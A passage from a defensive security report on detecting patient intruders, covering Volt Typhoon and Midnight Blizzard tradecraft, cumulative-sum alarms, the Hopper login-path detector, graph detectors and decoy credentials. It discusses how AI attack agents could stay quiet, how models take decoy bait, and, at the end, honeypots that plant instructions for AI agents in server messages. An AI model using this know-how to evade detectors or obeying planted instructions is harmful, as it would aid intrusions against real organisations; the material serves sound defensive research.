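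Before an intrusion, Volt Typhoon gathered information about a company's IT staff and their habits. At one victim, it exported records of successful logins from a domain controller, apparently to learn who normally logged in and when. CISA thinks the group sometimes used stolen accounts only during working hours to avoid triggering alerts.

| What the group did | Main trace | Pace |
|---|---|---|
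| Moved to four servers at a water utility | Remote logins with an administrator's account | Nine months |
| Copied the Active Directory database, which holds every account's scrambled password | Entries in the Windows application log | Three domain controllers in four years at one victim, twice in nine months at another |
| Took an administrator's browser history, then the saved passwords | File access over the network | About four months apart |

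One of the four servers at the water utility managed virtual machines and held saved connections to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Volt Typhoon looked through these connections. The group had spent nine months getting within reach of the equipment, and every login it used was valid.

Volt Typhoon left some distinctive traces. It occasionally used well-known password-stealing tools, and its operators sometimes repeated a command several times with small changes. Copying the directory database can produce events 216, 325, 326 and 327 in the Windows application log, which machines tend to keep for longer than the security log. The group also deleted selected logs, but clearing the security log creates event 1102. CISA recommends investigating every 1102 event, because companies seldom clear that log. CISA also found that many companies had no record of what their administrators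 normally did, so they had nothing to compare the intruder's logins with.

To remove such an intruder, CISA tells victims to assume that the group has the whole directory, to disconnect from the internet and to reset every password. They have to reset the password twice for the account that signs login tickets, because the directory stores that account's previous password as well as its current one.

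### Midnight Blizzard

Microsoft (2024) describes an intrusion that it detected in its own corporate systems on 12 January 2024. It went as follows:

1. The group guessed passwords for a limited number of accounts, with few attempts on each. It got into an old test account that had no second login factor.
2. It found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
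3. It created more applications, and a new user account to approve their access.
4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that opens mailboxes.
5. The new applications logged in to the mail system and collected email from corporate accounts.

The applications used OAuth, a standard that lets software reach data with tokens instead of a person's password. Such an application can keep its access after the company locks the account the intruder first stole.

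The guesses came through residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary home internet connections. The addresses change constantly and legitimate customers use them too, so Microsoft considers lists of hostile addresses useless here. But it also notes that the constant changes make some identity alerts more likely. The rotating addresses in the marimo case had the same effect.

Only the first step depended on keeping a count low. The later steps involved a new user, several new applications and a role that opens mailboxes, all of which are rare in most companies. One alert on the role would have been enough, however slowly the intruder had worked up to it, and Microsoft now points customers to a rule for this. One alert on a copied directory database would also be enough. Rules for rare events that an intruder can hardly avoid are probably the best defence against patient intruders,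 because a single event triggers them.

An alert for growing access would have missed the test application, because its access was already excessive before the attack. A review of old applications' access might have found the problem, and Microsoft recommends such a review, especially for unused identities. Microsoft's investigators traced the group through mail system access logs, helped by what they already knew of its habits.

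### Later findings on both groups

Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, found in its annual report that Volt Typhoon was still active through 2025 (The Record, *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*). Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said there were compromised sites that "we will never find". He expects that the largest electricity companies will be able to remove the group but that many water utilities never will. Dragos also found that a second group breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon, so the break-in and the long stay that follows can look like the work of different intruders.

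In October 2026 the telecoms company Lumen reported in *Silent Train* that Volt Typhoon hides where it connects from by relaying its traffic through chains of hacked home routers, internet-connected gadgets and business equipment, which it cleans up after each operation. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group could build a new chain in less than two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average, so a list of hostile addresses would be out of date within hours. An intruder that moves slowly inside a victim's network can evidently still change its outside connections very quickly, and the two-minute rebuilds suggest that the group has automated that part of the work.

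Over three years Lumen warned hundreds of victims. Some of the investigations that followed uncovered flaws unknown to the software's makers, at least four of which were confirmed. Those investigations began only after a warning from Lumen, which could see the relays, and this reflects poorly on the victims' own alarms. Lumen's count is also incomplete because the relay chains vanish so quickly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say that the operation also affected Energy Department facilities.

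Midnight Blizzard has been less consistent. Microsoft said that some parts of the attack, such as password guessing, grew as much as tenfold in February 2024 from an already large volume in January (quoted in Shefferman, 2024). By then Microsoft had announced the breach, so the group had less to gain from caution. Its recent work also relies on stolen logins. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) reports that since May 2026 a branch of the group has taken over the sign-in pages of hotels and similar businesses to infect travellers' devices and steal their credentials. ThreatRoundup's *APT29 Stopped Breaking In and Started Asking for Your Login* summarises a profile in which the security company CYFIRMA finds a general shift from hacking software suppliers to abusing sign-ins. If a travelling employee types a password into a hijacked sign-in page, the employer later sees a valid login with no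 failed guesses before it.

### Thresholds, windows and drifting baselines

Many detectors count events, such as failed logins, and raise an alert when the count exceeds a limit. The limit has to allow for ordinary mistakes. In a company of 10,000 people, 3% might mistype a password on a given day, which makes 300 failed logins. An intruder who tries one password a day on each of 20 accounts adds 20 more. No account comes near a lockout, and the total could easily vary by that much from day to day without an intruder.

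Detection rules can also miss slow intruders because they only link events that fall within the same time window. A window of an hour or a day suits an intruder who moves between machines in minutes. The intruder at the water utility reached the four servers at an average rate of about one every ten weeks. If the moves were evenly spaced, a rule that looks for an administrator's account reaching three unfamiliar servers in a week would never have counted more than one.

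A continually updated baseline instead absorbs small daily changes over time, whether a new job or a new intruder causes them. And if the intruder arrived before the company bought the detector, which is quite possible with a stay of five years, even the first baseline includes the intruder's activity.

### The cumulative sum test

Suppose a support technician's account contacts an average of 4 machines a day that it has not contacted in the past month, with a standard deviation of 2. The company raises an alert when the number exceeds 10. An intruder then uses the account to contact 2 more such machines a day, raising the average to 6. If the daily numbers follow a bell curve, they will exceed 10 only about once in 44 days, and that alert will look like a false alarm.

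A cumulative sum keeps the small excesses that a daily limit throws away. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the test in 1954 for quality control in industry. If *x* is today's number, the company calculates

*S* = max(0, *S* from yesterday + *x* − 4 − 1)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 10. The 4 is the normal average. The 1 is an allowance, which is half of the increase that the company wants to detect. Without an intruder the sum tends to fall by 1 a day and stays close to zero. With the intruder it gains 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 a day on average, and passes 10 on about day 11.

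Standard tables for the test give the average wait more exactly, again for a bell curve:

| Extra machines a day | Days until the daily limit raises an alert | Days until the cumulative sum raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a false alarm) | 740 | 930 |
| 1 | 160 | 38 |
| 2 | 44 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2 |

The cumulative sum detects the slow intruder about four times as fast as the daily limit, with slightly fewer false alarms. The daily limit is still better at detecting a sudden burst, so it makes sense to run both.

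One false alarm per account every 930 days amounts to about 11 a day across 10,000 accounts, and that is for a single feature. A company that also tracked logins, downloads and other features, 20 in all, would get about 215 alarms a day. Nearly all of them would be false, because hardly any accounts are hostile.

Slow intruders give the defender more time to detect them. If the company raises the alarm level from 10 to 16, false alarms for one feature drop to about one every two days, and the test takes about 16 days to find the intruder instead of 10. The extra six days hardly matter against someone who stays for months. Actual numbers will be worse, because real accounts have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts and their activity changes on weekends and at month-end. A company should run the test on its old logs before letting it page anyone.

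Now suppose the baseline adapts, moving 5% of the way towards the new level each day. On the first day the intruder's average is 2 above the baseline. By day *t* the gap has shrunk to 2 × 0.95^(*t* − 1), and the expected sum changes by that gap minus 1. The sum rises more and more slowly, peaks at about 6.5 on day 14, and is back at zero by day 33, so the expected sum never triggers an alarm. A run of busy days could still trigger one, but the chance gets smaller every week. By day 33 the baseline has reached 5.6, so most of the intruder's activity counts as normal.

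### Remedies and what they cost

The company could freeze the baseline, for instance by comparing every later day with the first quarter of the year. The alarm in the example then comes after about 10 days again. But if a tenth of the 10,000 accounts change role each year, someone has to set about four new reference periods every working day. Each reset could also accept an intruder's habits as normal, so a manager should confirm that the job has changed.

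A version that takes less work keeps the adapting baseline and tracks how it changes. In the example, the baseline rises by 1 within two weeks, which daily variation alone would seldom cause. A monthly list of the accounts whose baselines have moved most without a recorded change of job might be short enough for one person to read. Neither version helps if the intruder was already active in the reference period.

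Comparing an account with its peers can help when an intruder has been active long enough to look normal in the account's own history. Mandiant recommends ranking data to find outliers and comparing systems with others known to be good. If five technicians do the same work and one of their accounts contacts three times as many new machines as the rest, that account stands out however long it has been doing so. Peer comparison is less sensitive than comparison with an account's own history, because colleagues differ. An account that contacts 6 new machines a day when others contact 4 may just belong to someone who works harder. Someone also has to keep the peer groups up to date, and many service accounts have no peers. The old test application at Microsoft, for example, may well have been the only one of its kind.

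All of this requires logs that go back far enough, but according to Mandiant, companies usually keep detailed endpoint records for only 7 to 30 days. Keeping everything is expensive, so Mandiant suggests copying a selection to long-term storage, starting with logins, program starts, access to sensitive systems and privilege escalations. It also recommends an alert when a source unexpectedly stops sending logs. A central copy also preserves the evidence if an intruder deletes the logs on one machine, as Volt Typhoon did.

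For baselines alone, a company can keep much less data. Twenty numbers a day for each of 10,000 accounts come to 73 million a year, which take up less than 600 megabytes. Any company can afford to store that for a decade. But investigators still need the fuller records, because daily numbers won't show which files an intruder opened.

The last remedy is to collect weak signals about each identity over months, but this is worthwhile only for rare signals, because a long window makes coincidences common. A signal that affects 1% of accounts on any one day will affect about 60% of them at some point in 90 days. If the company looks for accounts with three such signals, and the signals are independent, it will find about 2,100 among its 10,000 accounts. With signals that affect one account in 10,000 a day, such as a cleared security log, it would expect to find one account with all three about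 every 35 years. Real signals are not independent, because an administrator who rebuilds a server may cause several at once, but rare signals would still produce far fewer coincidences than common ones.

The company also has to know which records belong to the same person or program. An administrator may have an everyday account, a privileged account and a cloud identity, each under a different name. In one of Mandiant's cases, the logs showed all traffic from one part of a client's network to the cloud under a single address, so nobody could tell which machines had been hacked. A record of what every employee did for months is also sensitive, so the company will need rules about who may read it.

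### Whether attack agents will be patient

Slow intrusions are hard for people to sustain, because an operator who checks on a stolen account once a week for two years has to remember what it is for and can look after only so many. An agent can keep notes and run on a schedule. A full run on AISI's 32-step test network cost about $85. Spread over 100 days, that would be less than a dollar a day, plus the cost of rereading the notes each time. The framework behind the 2025 espionage campaign already kept a record of each target so that work could resume after a break. Language models are also good at the kind of reading that Volt Typhoon did, such as going through login records to learn when an administrator is usually at work.

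If that is right, slow intrusions could increase more in number than in quality. States have had to reserve their skilled operators for targets that matter to them. With agents, a state could also leave a hidden foothold in thousands of small companies in case one became useful.

Most reported AI intrusions have so far been fast or noisy. The suspected agent that entered through marimo copied a database in 69 minutes, and the attacker in the Unit 42 case finished in less than ten hours. McCarthy and Ramati called the successful attacks they saw this autumn noisy, and the FBI expects ARTEX to set off alerts. Attackers have good reasons to hurry. A ransomware group earns nothing while it waits. Stolen tokens expire, and a victim may fix the flaw or change the password at any time. An agent that runs for months on a hosted model gives the provider months to notice it, though this doesn't apply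 to models that attackers run themselves. An operator whose agent tries hundreds of targets also has less reason to stay hidden in any one network than a team that spent weeks breaking into it.

There is some evidence of AI agents acting carefully. The agents in Hugging Face's network tested destructive requests without carrying them out, and spent one day mostly on quiet reconnaissance. In the operation that Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, agents kept changing their malware until security products stopped recognising it. Neither case shows the kind of patience this section describes. Agents spent two months at OpenAI's package server, which is closer in duration, but they tried whatever they could think of and were slow because finding a way through took time.

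The reported cases are also a biased sample, because defenders find noisy intrusions first. In Mandiant's figures for 2025, about 12% of intrusions had gone undiscovered for more than six months. Suppose an espionage group put a patient agent into a network on 1 July 2026. The victim would discover it on 31 October if it stayed for 122 days, the median for espionage, and at the end of July 2027 if it stayed for about 13 months, the average for intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor. The lack of well-documented patient agents in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

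Attackers' use of slow AI agents will most likely depend on their motive. Criminals will probably stay fast because speed is profitable. Espionage groups, and those preparing for sabotage, have the most use for a patient agent and the most experience of what it should do, but they may not use one for the whole intrusion. GTG-1002 apparently passed footholds from its agents to other teams, much as a separate group gains initial access for Volt Typhoon, so a quiet intruder may follow a noisy agent. A company that has stopped a fast intrusion should keep watching the accounts and machines it touched for several months, with alerts set to detect small changes.

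## Hopper and the tracing of login paths

Baselines that follow one account at a time can miss an intruder who switches accounts, because the activity on each account may look normal. Hopper, a detector presented at the USENIX Security conference, joins logins made under different accounts into one person's path. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) tested the detector on internal logins at the file-storage company Dropbox. Hopper predates attack agents, and its designers had human intruders in mind.

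### How Hopper works

The first machine an intruder compromises seldom gives access to what the intruder wants. Sooner or later, the intruder has to log in as someone else and enter a machine that the first victim could not. Hopper looks for paths with both features:

1. It draws a graph in which each machine is a point and each login is an arrow, labelled with the time and the account.
2. For each new login, it looks for earlier logins that could have led to it. An earlier login qualifies if it arrived at the machine where the new one starts, no more than 24 hours before. Dropbox chose 24 hours because its remote sessions could last no longer.
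3. It repeats the search backwards, if possible to an employee's own computer, and treats that computer's owner as the user behind the whole path.
4. If the path clearly switches to another user's credentials, Hopper raises an alert when it reaches a machine that the original user has not logged in to during the past 30 days.

Hopper uses the 30 days of login history in place of a list of permissions, so its graph shows which machines people logged in to rather than which machines their accounts could reach.

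### Four ordinary logins at Larkfield

Dana is a developer at Larkfield and Omar is an administrator. One morning the logs contain these four logins, and no others reached the same servers in the previous 24 hours:

| Login | Time | From | To | Account | Days with the same login in the past 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Dana's laptop | Build server | dana | 20 |
| 2 | 09:40 | Build server | Test server | dana | 9 |
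| 3 | 10:15 | Test server | Update server | omar | 6 |
| 4 | 10:31 | Update server | Booking database | omar | 4 |

Each login is normal for its account, so a detector that looks for rare logins would flag none of them. Hopper traces login 4 back through logins 3 and 2 to login 1, because each is the only login that could have led to the next. The path therefore began on Dana's laptop and switched to Omar's account on the test server. Login 3 raises no alert because Dana sometimes uses the update server too. Login 4 does raise one, because it reaches the booking database, which Dana has never logged in to.

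Now suppose Omar had also logged in to the test server at 08:30. Either Omar or someone on Dana's laptop could have made login 3, and the logs don't show which. Hopper scores such unclear paths on three measures: the rarest login before the switch, the rarest login from the switch onwards, and the number of days on which any path has linked the first machine to the last. For each measure, it finds the share of past paths that were less rare, and it multiplies the three shares. Shares of 60%, 70% and 99% would give a score of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.42.

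The company sets a daily budget for these alerts. If the budget is five, Hopper raises an alert when the new path is at least as suspicious as the 150th most suspicious path of the past 30 days. A score of 0.42 would probably fall well short of that, so Hopper could miss the intruder because of Omar's earlier login.

### Results at Dropbox

The data covered 784 million successful logins over 15 months, by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines. Most were by-products of printing, software updates and other automatic jobs. Filtering these out left 3.5 million, with about 4,100 on a typical day.

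Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in its network, so the researchers added 326 simulated attacks that started from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees. Some attacks spread as widely as possible, some looked for any machine the victim could not reach, and some targeted a high-value server. Dropbox's red team also carried out one intrusion. Ho and colleagues compared Hopper with the best earlier detector, which flags rare logins unless they fit a pattern common among similar users and machines.

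| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms in 396 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 309 of 327 (94.5%) | 3,560, or 9 a day |
| Earlier detector, set to match Hopper's detection rate | 309 of 327 | 27,927, or 71 a day |
| Earlier detector, set to match Hopper's false alarms | 156 of 327 (47.7%) | 3,556, or 9 a day |

An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert could review nine in an hour and a half. But a company with one intrusion a year would see more than 3,000 false alarms for every real attack. Many of Dropbox's false alarms came from administrators setting up laptops for new owners.

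Hopper missed 18 attacks. In nine of them, the logs had the wrong owner or type for a machine. In the other nine, the intruder used only routes that legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days, as in the second version of the Larkfield example. Hopper would have caught all of these nine with a budget of 11 alerts a day instead of 5.

The detection rate is probably somewhat inflated, because the simulated attacks were based on the same assumptions about intruders' goals as Hopper. The testers' attack is better evidence, because the researchers required only that the testers move between machines by logging in. Hopper ranked their path as the most suspicious of the day. But this was a single attack, at a company that had worked to limit its employees' access. Where most staff can already reach everything, Hopper has nothing to detect because an intruder doesn't need to switch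 accounts.

### Detectors that learn the normal graph

Most later research instead used a model that learns which machines normally connect and flags unlikely connections. In *EULER*, King and Huang detected lateral movement by finding unlikely directed edges in a graph that changes over time.

Their detector, Euler, divides the logs into short time windows and draws a graph for each. A graph neural network, a model that learns from connections, represents each machine as a list of numbers based on its neighbours. A second network tracks how these lists change over time. Bouček and Husák explain in *Replication* that Euler then multiplies two machines' lists number by number, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability of a connection between them. For example, the lists (2, 1) and (1, 1) give a total of 3 and a probability of 95%, while changing the second list to (−1,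 −1) gives a total of −3 and a probability of 5%.

Such a detector doesn't rely on assumptions about what an intruder wants, and it may flag a strange connection even if the account never changes. But it scores each connection separately, and Euler's graph doesn't record which account made each one. Euler would probably rate all four Larkfield logins as likely.

### The Los Alamos dataset

Dropbox's logs are private, so researchers have mostly tested graph detectors on logs that Los Alamos National Laboratory released in 2015. They cover about 16,000 machines over 58 days, during which a team of testers attacked the real network. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, a study from France's cybersecurity agency, explains why results on this dataset are hard to trust:

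- All the labelled attacks belong to one intrusion, and almost all come from one machine. A detector that finds half of them has not shown that it would find half of all intrusions.
- The labels cover only part of what the testers did, so some "false alarms" may be real.
- The first attack comes in the 42nd hour. A detector trained only on earlier data never sees a full working week.
- The labelled attacks all used NTLM, an older Windows login protocol. Several studies discarded every other kind of login, which removed most of the harmless events that could have caused false alarms. A company can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which protocol an intruder will use.

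One study also left out many users whom the testers had not compromised, which is even less realistic. Larroche put back all remote logins and retested three well-known detectors. The ranking score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hostile login as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Average precision is roughly the share of alerts that flag hostile logins, averaged over stricter and looser alarm settings.

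| Detector | Ranking score: published | Ranking score: retested | Average precision: published | Average precision: retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 94% | 78% | Not given | 0.00% |
| Euler | 99.1% | 98.0% | 5.2% | 0.02% |
| Argus | 99.8% | 98.4% | 32.3% | 0.09% |

The ranking scores of Euler and Argus hardly changed, but their precision collapsed because hostile logins are so rare. The retest had 702 hostile logins among 370 million, or about one in 526,000. With a ranking score of 98.4%, the average hostile login still ranks below nearly six million harmless ones. Argus's precision is hundreds of times better than chance, but far too low for a team that has to review the alerts.

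The other common test, OpTC, uses data from a simulated network of about 1,000 machines. Earlier studies had counted all of the roughly 25,000 connections from compromised machines as hostile, but Larroche could trace only 249 of them to actual lateral movement. The three detectors did about as well as random guessing on those 249.

Bouček and Husák came close to reproducing Euler's ranking score on the Los Alamos data, but they could not reproduce the results of another detector, Jbeil. Jbeil's published code tested whether two machines would connect, not whether the connection was hostile. Its reported precision on the Los Alamos data was 99%, but Bouček and Husák measured less than 0.1%.

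In *Are We There Yet?*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested five graph detectors on 101 days of traffic from a real company, with simulated attacks. Performance fell significantly, and false alarms increased. *LMDG* (2025) describes a framework for generating more realistic attack data, which is meant to reduce the dependence on old datasets.

### Newer detectors

*CyberGFM* (King, Trindade and colleagues, 2026) returns to analysing paths. Its detector treats a route through the network as a sentence and each machine as a word. A small language model learns to fill in missing words, and the detector treats a connection as suspicious if the model gives it a low probability. The detector reached an average precision of 76% on the Los Alamos data, against 23% for Argus in the same test.

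The test used only NTLM logins from the first 14 days, and the researchers split the harmless logins into training and test sets without regard to date. The model therefore trained on normal activity that took place during and after the attack, which no company could do when trying to detect an attack in progress. The researchers did this because many machines first appear after the attack begins, and the model can't represent a machine that wasn't in its training data. This limitation would be serious in a cloud where new workloads start every few minutes.

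In *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model*, Larroche (2025) instead used a general graph model with no training on security data. The detector, UltraLMD++, compares the current hour with all past hours and with the most similar past hours, then lowers the score of odd connections that have no other odd connections nearby. If analysts reviewed the ten most suspicious connections in each hour, they would find 18% of the distinct hostile ones, compared with 11% using Argus. Finding one hostile connection may be enough to uncover an intrusion, but reviewing 240 alerts a day would take 40 hours at ten minutes each.

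Argus shows how much the choice of test matters. These are its average precision scores on the same Los Alamos data:

| Who tested Argus | What the test counted | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Its developers | NTLM logins from the first 14 days, with repeats merged | 32.3% |
| King and colleagues, 2026 | NTLM logins from the first 14 days, divided without regard to date | 22.8% |
| Larroche, 2025 | Remote logins over the whole period, with repeats merged within each hour | 0.65% |
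| Larroche, 2026 | Every remote login over the whole period | 0.09% |

Hopper's results don't belong in this table because they come from a smaller network and different attacks. Nobody appears to have run Hopper and the newer detectors on the same company's logs, so it is unclear whether learning the graph works better than looking for a change of account. Hopper started from the observation that much login traffic is anomalous without being malicious, and Hack in Paris' *LATMA*, the page for a conference talk on a later path-based tool, makes the same point.

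### Speed and parallel work

Ho and colleagues excluded malware that spreads by itself from Hopper's scope. An attack agent is closer to the human intruders they had in mind, because it steals credentials, logs in with them and chooses where to go next. The two features Hopper looks for don't depend on whether a person or a model logs in.

An attacker's speed alone should not defeat Hopper, because Hopper can check each login as it arrives. Processing the whole dataset took about two hours of computing time. Fast attackers are a bigger problem for detectors that work in time windows. UltraLMD++ can't score a connection until the one-hour window containing it ends, and an hour is about twice the average breakout time of criminal intruders in 2025.

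When agents work in parallel, it is harder to reconstruct the path that led to a login. If the path runs through three shared servers that each received 20 logins in the past day, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible paths, only one of them real. Dropbox avoided this problem because most employees logged in directly to the server they needed, and over 90% of machines received logins from ten or fewer others. Eight agents working through the same few servers would add many possible paths, and it would more often be unclear whether someone had switched accounts.

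Each extra login an attacker makes gives Hopper another chance to detect the attack. Hopper detected 107 of the 110 simulated attacks that spread as widely as possible, where an alert on any one login counted as detecting the attack. The greater risk may be too many alerts about one intrusion, since Hopper merges only alerts for identical paths. A company could group the alerts by the user at the start of the path and send them to the person on call as one case.

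Hopper also ignores failed logins, so it misses the traces an agent leaves when it tests stolen credentials. Ho and colleagues suggest adding failed logins as a signal.

### Where the chain breaks

A single missing record can keep Hopper from raising an alert. If the test server's log had lost login 2 in the first Larkfield example, login 3 would have no known cause. When a path seems to begin on a server, Hopper treats the account in the first recorded login as belonging to the person behind the path, so it would attribute logins 3 and 4 to Omar and raise no alert. Losing login 1 would not matter, because login 2 already shows Dana's name. Hopper needs the records of the other three logins. If each has a 95% chance of reaching the central log, all three will be there 86% of the time. If the chance is 80%, that falls to 51%.

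A company could list logins made from a server by accounts that had not recently logged in to that server. At Larkfield, this list would have included login 3 despite the gap. Scheduled jobs also make such logins all day, so the list would need exceptions for known automation.

Hopper's exceptions would be a problem in some recent AI intrusions. To reduce false alarms, it ignores single logins from machines less than a week old. The agents at Hugging Face enrolled temporary machines in the private network 181 times, so Hopper might have ignored many of their logins. Hopper also ignores approved service accounts when an employee's machine uses them directly. This is reasonable for an account that can only start a test, but not for one that can create other accounts, like Larkfield's pipeline account.

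Hopper also exempts gateways, on the assumption that anyone who logs in through one has passed a strong identity check, such as a password and a hardware key. In the marimo intrusion of 10 May, the attacker got through a gateway with only a login key from the secrets store. A company that uses this method should exempt only gateways that require a second factor.

A more basic gap is that Hopper's rule for joining logins would have found no connection between the notebook and the gateway in the same intrusion. The intruder used the stolen keys from elsewhere, so no login ran from one to the other. Grouping the cloud requests by credential reveals the misuse of the notebook's key but doesn't link that misuse to the gateway's login key.

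### Extending the paths to cloud identities

To follow such an intruder, a detector needs to link credentials as well as machines. It could connect two events if they belong to the same session, if the token used in the second was issued in the first, or if the second is a login with a secret that was read in the first. Only the secrets store's log can supply the last kind of link, and only if it records which secret each identity read.

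Microsoft has built the first kind of link into its cloud. *Strengthen identity threat detection and response with linkable token identifiers* (2025) announced identifiers that connect activity in email, files, chat and programming interfaces to one original sign-in. Every token from that sign-in carries a shared session identifier and its own unique identifier. Analysts previously had to match separate logs, often with limited accuracy. In one case Microsoft studied, an intruder stole a user's credentials through a fake sign-in, opened a new session and created applications to keep access and steal data.

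The session identifier is created when a person signs in interactively, and it should connect the stolen session to the creation of those applications. But an application later signs in with its own credentials, so analysts would need the record of its creation to continue the path. A service account that never signs in interactively has the same problem. Microsoft also notes that some combined email log entries and background processes lack the identifiers. The identifiers are tools for investigating an intrusion, and Microsoft gives no detection rate or false-alarm count for them.

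Research on automatic detection is at an early stage. *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection* (2025) proposes a graph of users, roles and resources that changes over time, and calls the use of such models on cloud identity logs a substantial research gap. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) found that researchers still often studied permissions, identities and behaviour separately. It tests whether adding an account's recent activity helps analysts decide which permission changes to review first, a narrower task than following an intruder from one identity to the next.

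A company can test the idea on its own logs without waiting for a finished product. Its testers could take a harmless key from one workload, use it to read a second credential, and log in somewhere else with that credential. If analysts can't trace the last login back to the first workload, they will know which record is missing.

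## Decoy accounts, credentials and hosts

Hopper needs several login records to trace an intruder, but a decoy needs only one, because nobody at the company has a legitimate reason to use it. If Larkfield creates an account for an employee who doesn't exist, any attempt to log in to it is strong evidence of an intruder, whenever it happens. This doesn't depend on a baseline of normal activity, so a patient intruder can't avoid detection by gradually shifting one. Very few harmless events involve a decoy, so a much larger share of the alerts should be real.

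### Types of decoy

Besides honeypots, companies can plant decoy data, known as honeytokens. *PHANTOM* traces honeytokens to the researcher Lance Spitzner, who described four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. *PHANTOM* (2026) also notes that later work has extended them to the cloud. Larkfield might use these:

| Decoy | Example at Larkfield | What triggers the alert |
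|---|---|---|
| Machine | A server called "payroll-archive" with no real job | Any connection to it |
| Account | An administrator who never existed | Any login attempt, even with a wrong password |
| Cloud key | A key in the pipeline's settings that opens nothing | Any request made with the key |
| Stored secret | A fake gateway login in the secrets store | Anyone reading it |
| Document | A list of passwords with a link to a unique web address | A program that opens the file and loads the link |
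| Database record | A dental practice that doesn't exist | Any query that returns the record |

A decoy key raises an alert when an intruder uses it, not when they copy it, while a stored decoy secret raises one as soon as someone reads it. Decoy documents are less dependable because an agent may extract the text without loading the link that triggers the alert, so it helps to put a decoy key in the text as well.

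In *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, Cox (2026), co-founder of Tracebit, which sells decoys, recommends giving every container its own decoy key. A single shared decoy key could have shown Hugging Face that someone had got into a worker, and separate keys could have shown which worker it was. Either approach would have worked only if the agents had tried a decoy key.

### The chance of touching a decoy

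Suppose an intruder finds 200 credentials, 5 of them decoys, and tries 40 at random. It leaves 160 alone. The chance that the first decoy is among those 160 is 160/200. If it is, the chance for the second is 159/199, and so on. The chance of touching at least one decoy is therefore

1 − (160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196) ≈ 68%.

The chance falls if the intruder tries fewer credentials, or recognises some of the decoys and skips them:

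| Credentials tried | Recognises no decoys | Recognises 3 of 5 | Recognises 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| 40 | 68% | 37% | 20% |
| 100 | 97% | 76% | 51% |

The formula doesn't include time, so an intruder who tries one credential a week, and needs about nine months to get through 40, runs the same 68% risk as an agent that tries them all in a minute. Adding five decoys raises the risk to 89%.

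The alert also has to come before the intruder finds something valuable. Suppose 5 of the genuine credentials open the customer database, and the intruder tries credentials at random until it hits one of these or a decoy. With 5 decoys, the chance that it hits a decoy first is 5 / (5 + 5) = 50%. With 15 decoys, it would be 75%. If Larkfield instead kept 5 decoys and removed four of the five database credentials, it would be 83%, so removing old credentials also makes decoys more effective.

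### How current models respond to decoys

Real intruders don't choose at random, and current models seem to touch decoys more often than the formula predicts. In Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, ten models attacked an AWS test account containing decoys, across 951 runs. Tracebit reports that in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded. The company chose where to put the decoys in its own test account, so a customer may see a lower figure.

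Models also take bait that many people would avoid. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study in which Prinos, Brush and Denton showed 21 models 174 snapshots of material such as file lists and web traffic. The models had to mark what they would attack and what looked like a trap. The models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human testers. Even when a model had called something a trap in its reasoning, it still chose to attack it 73% of the time. Decoys made the human testers 22% less likely to go after real weaknesses, but had no significant effect of this kind on the models.

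*Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered only once, without tools or memory. The models also faced no penalty for marking a suspected trap, whereas an intruder on a real network risks discovery.

An experiment with working agents shows more clearly what decoys add. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set up a small web service that leaked a real key through a forgotten page, and had a small language model attack three versions of it 20 times each:

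| Version | Attacks that stole the records | Attackers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak stopped the theft, and the decoy detected the attacker. In an earlier test, Ghifiardi had placed decoys beside the leak. The agent ignored them, took the real key and got the records in six requests. Each of the two set-ups was run only once, with a model far weaker than the leading ones. But a stronger agent would probably also stop looking once it had what it needed, so decoys work best where an intruder has to pass them.

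*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), from the Carnegie Mellon group behind Incalmo, tested decoy placement and response on larger networks by running scripted attackers in imitations of real companies. Passive decoys usually delayed the attackers without stopping them. In the Equifax imitation, decoy machines, credentials and data slowed one attacker by 49%, but slowed another, which already knew the network's layout, by only 2.5%. In a different network, leaking a false map and concentrating the decoys around the physical equipment slowed an informed attacker by a factor of 3.2.

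Stopping an attacker required a defence that detected contact with a decoy and responded, for example by restoring the machine the contact came from. With 10 decoy machines and 50 decoy credentials in the Equifax imitation, one attacker still achieved 86% of its goals. With more detailed monitoring of each machine, that fell to 3%. Singer and colleagues also tested an attacker run by Claude Sonnet 3.7. It stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none with them, but that difference could be due to chance. Better evidence that the decoys diverted it is that it spent about 90% of its commands on them.

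### Planted instructions and response times

A decoy can also contain text meant for a language model. In 2024, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, used such text to look for agents among ordinary attacks. As Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe, the group put decoy servers online at ten addresses and applied two tests:

1. The server's messages included an instruction to do something unusual. A fixed script would ignore it, but a language model or a person might comply.
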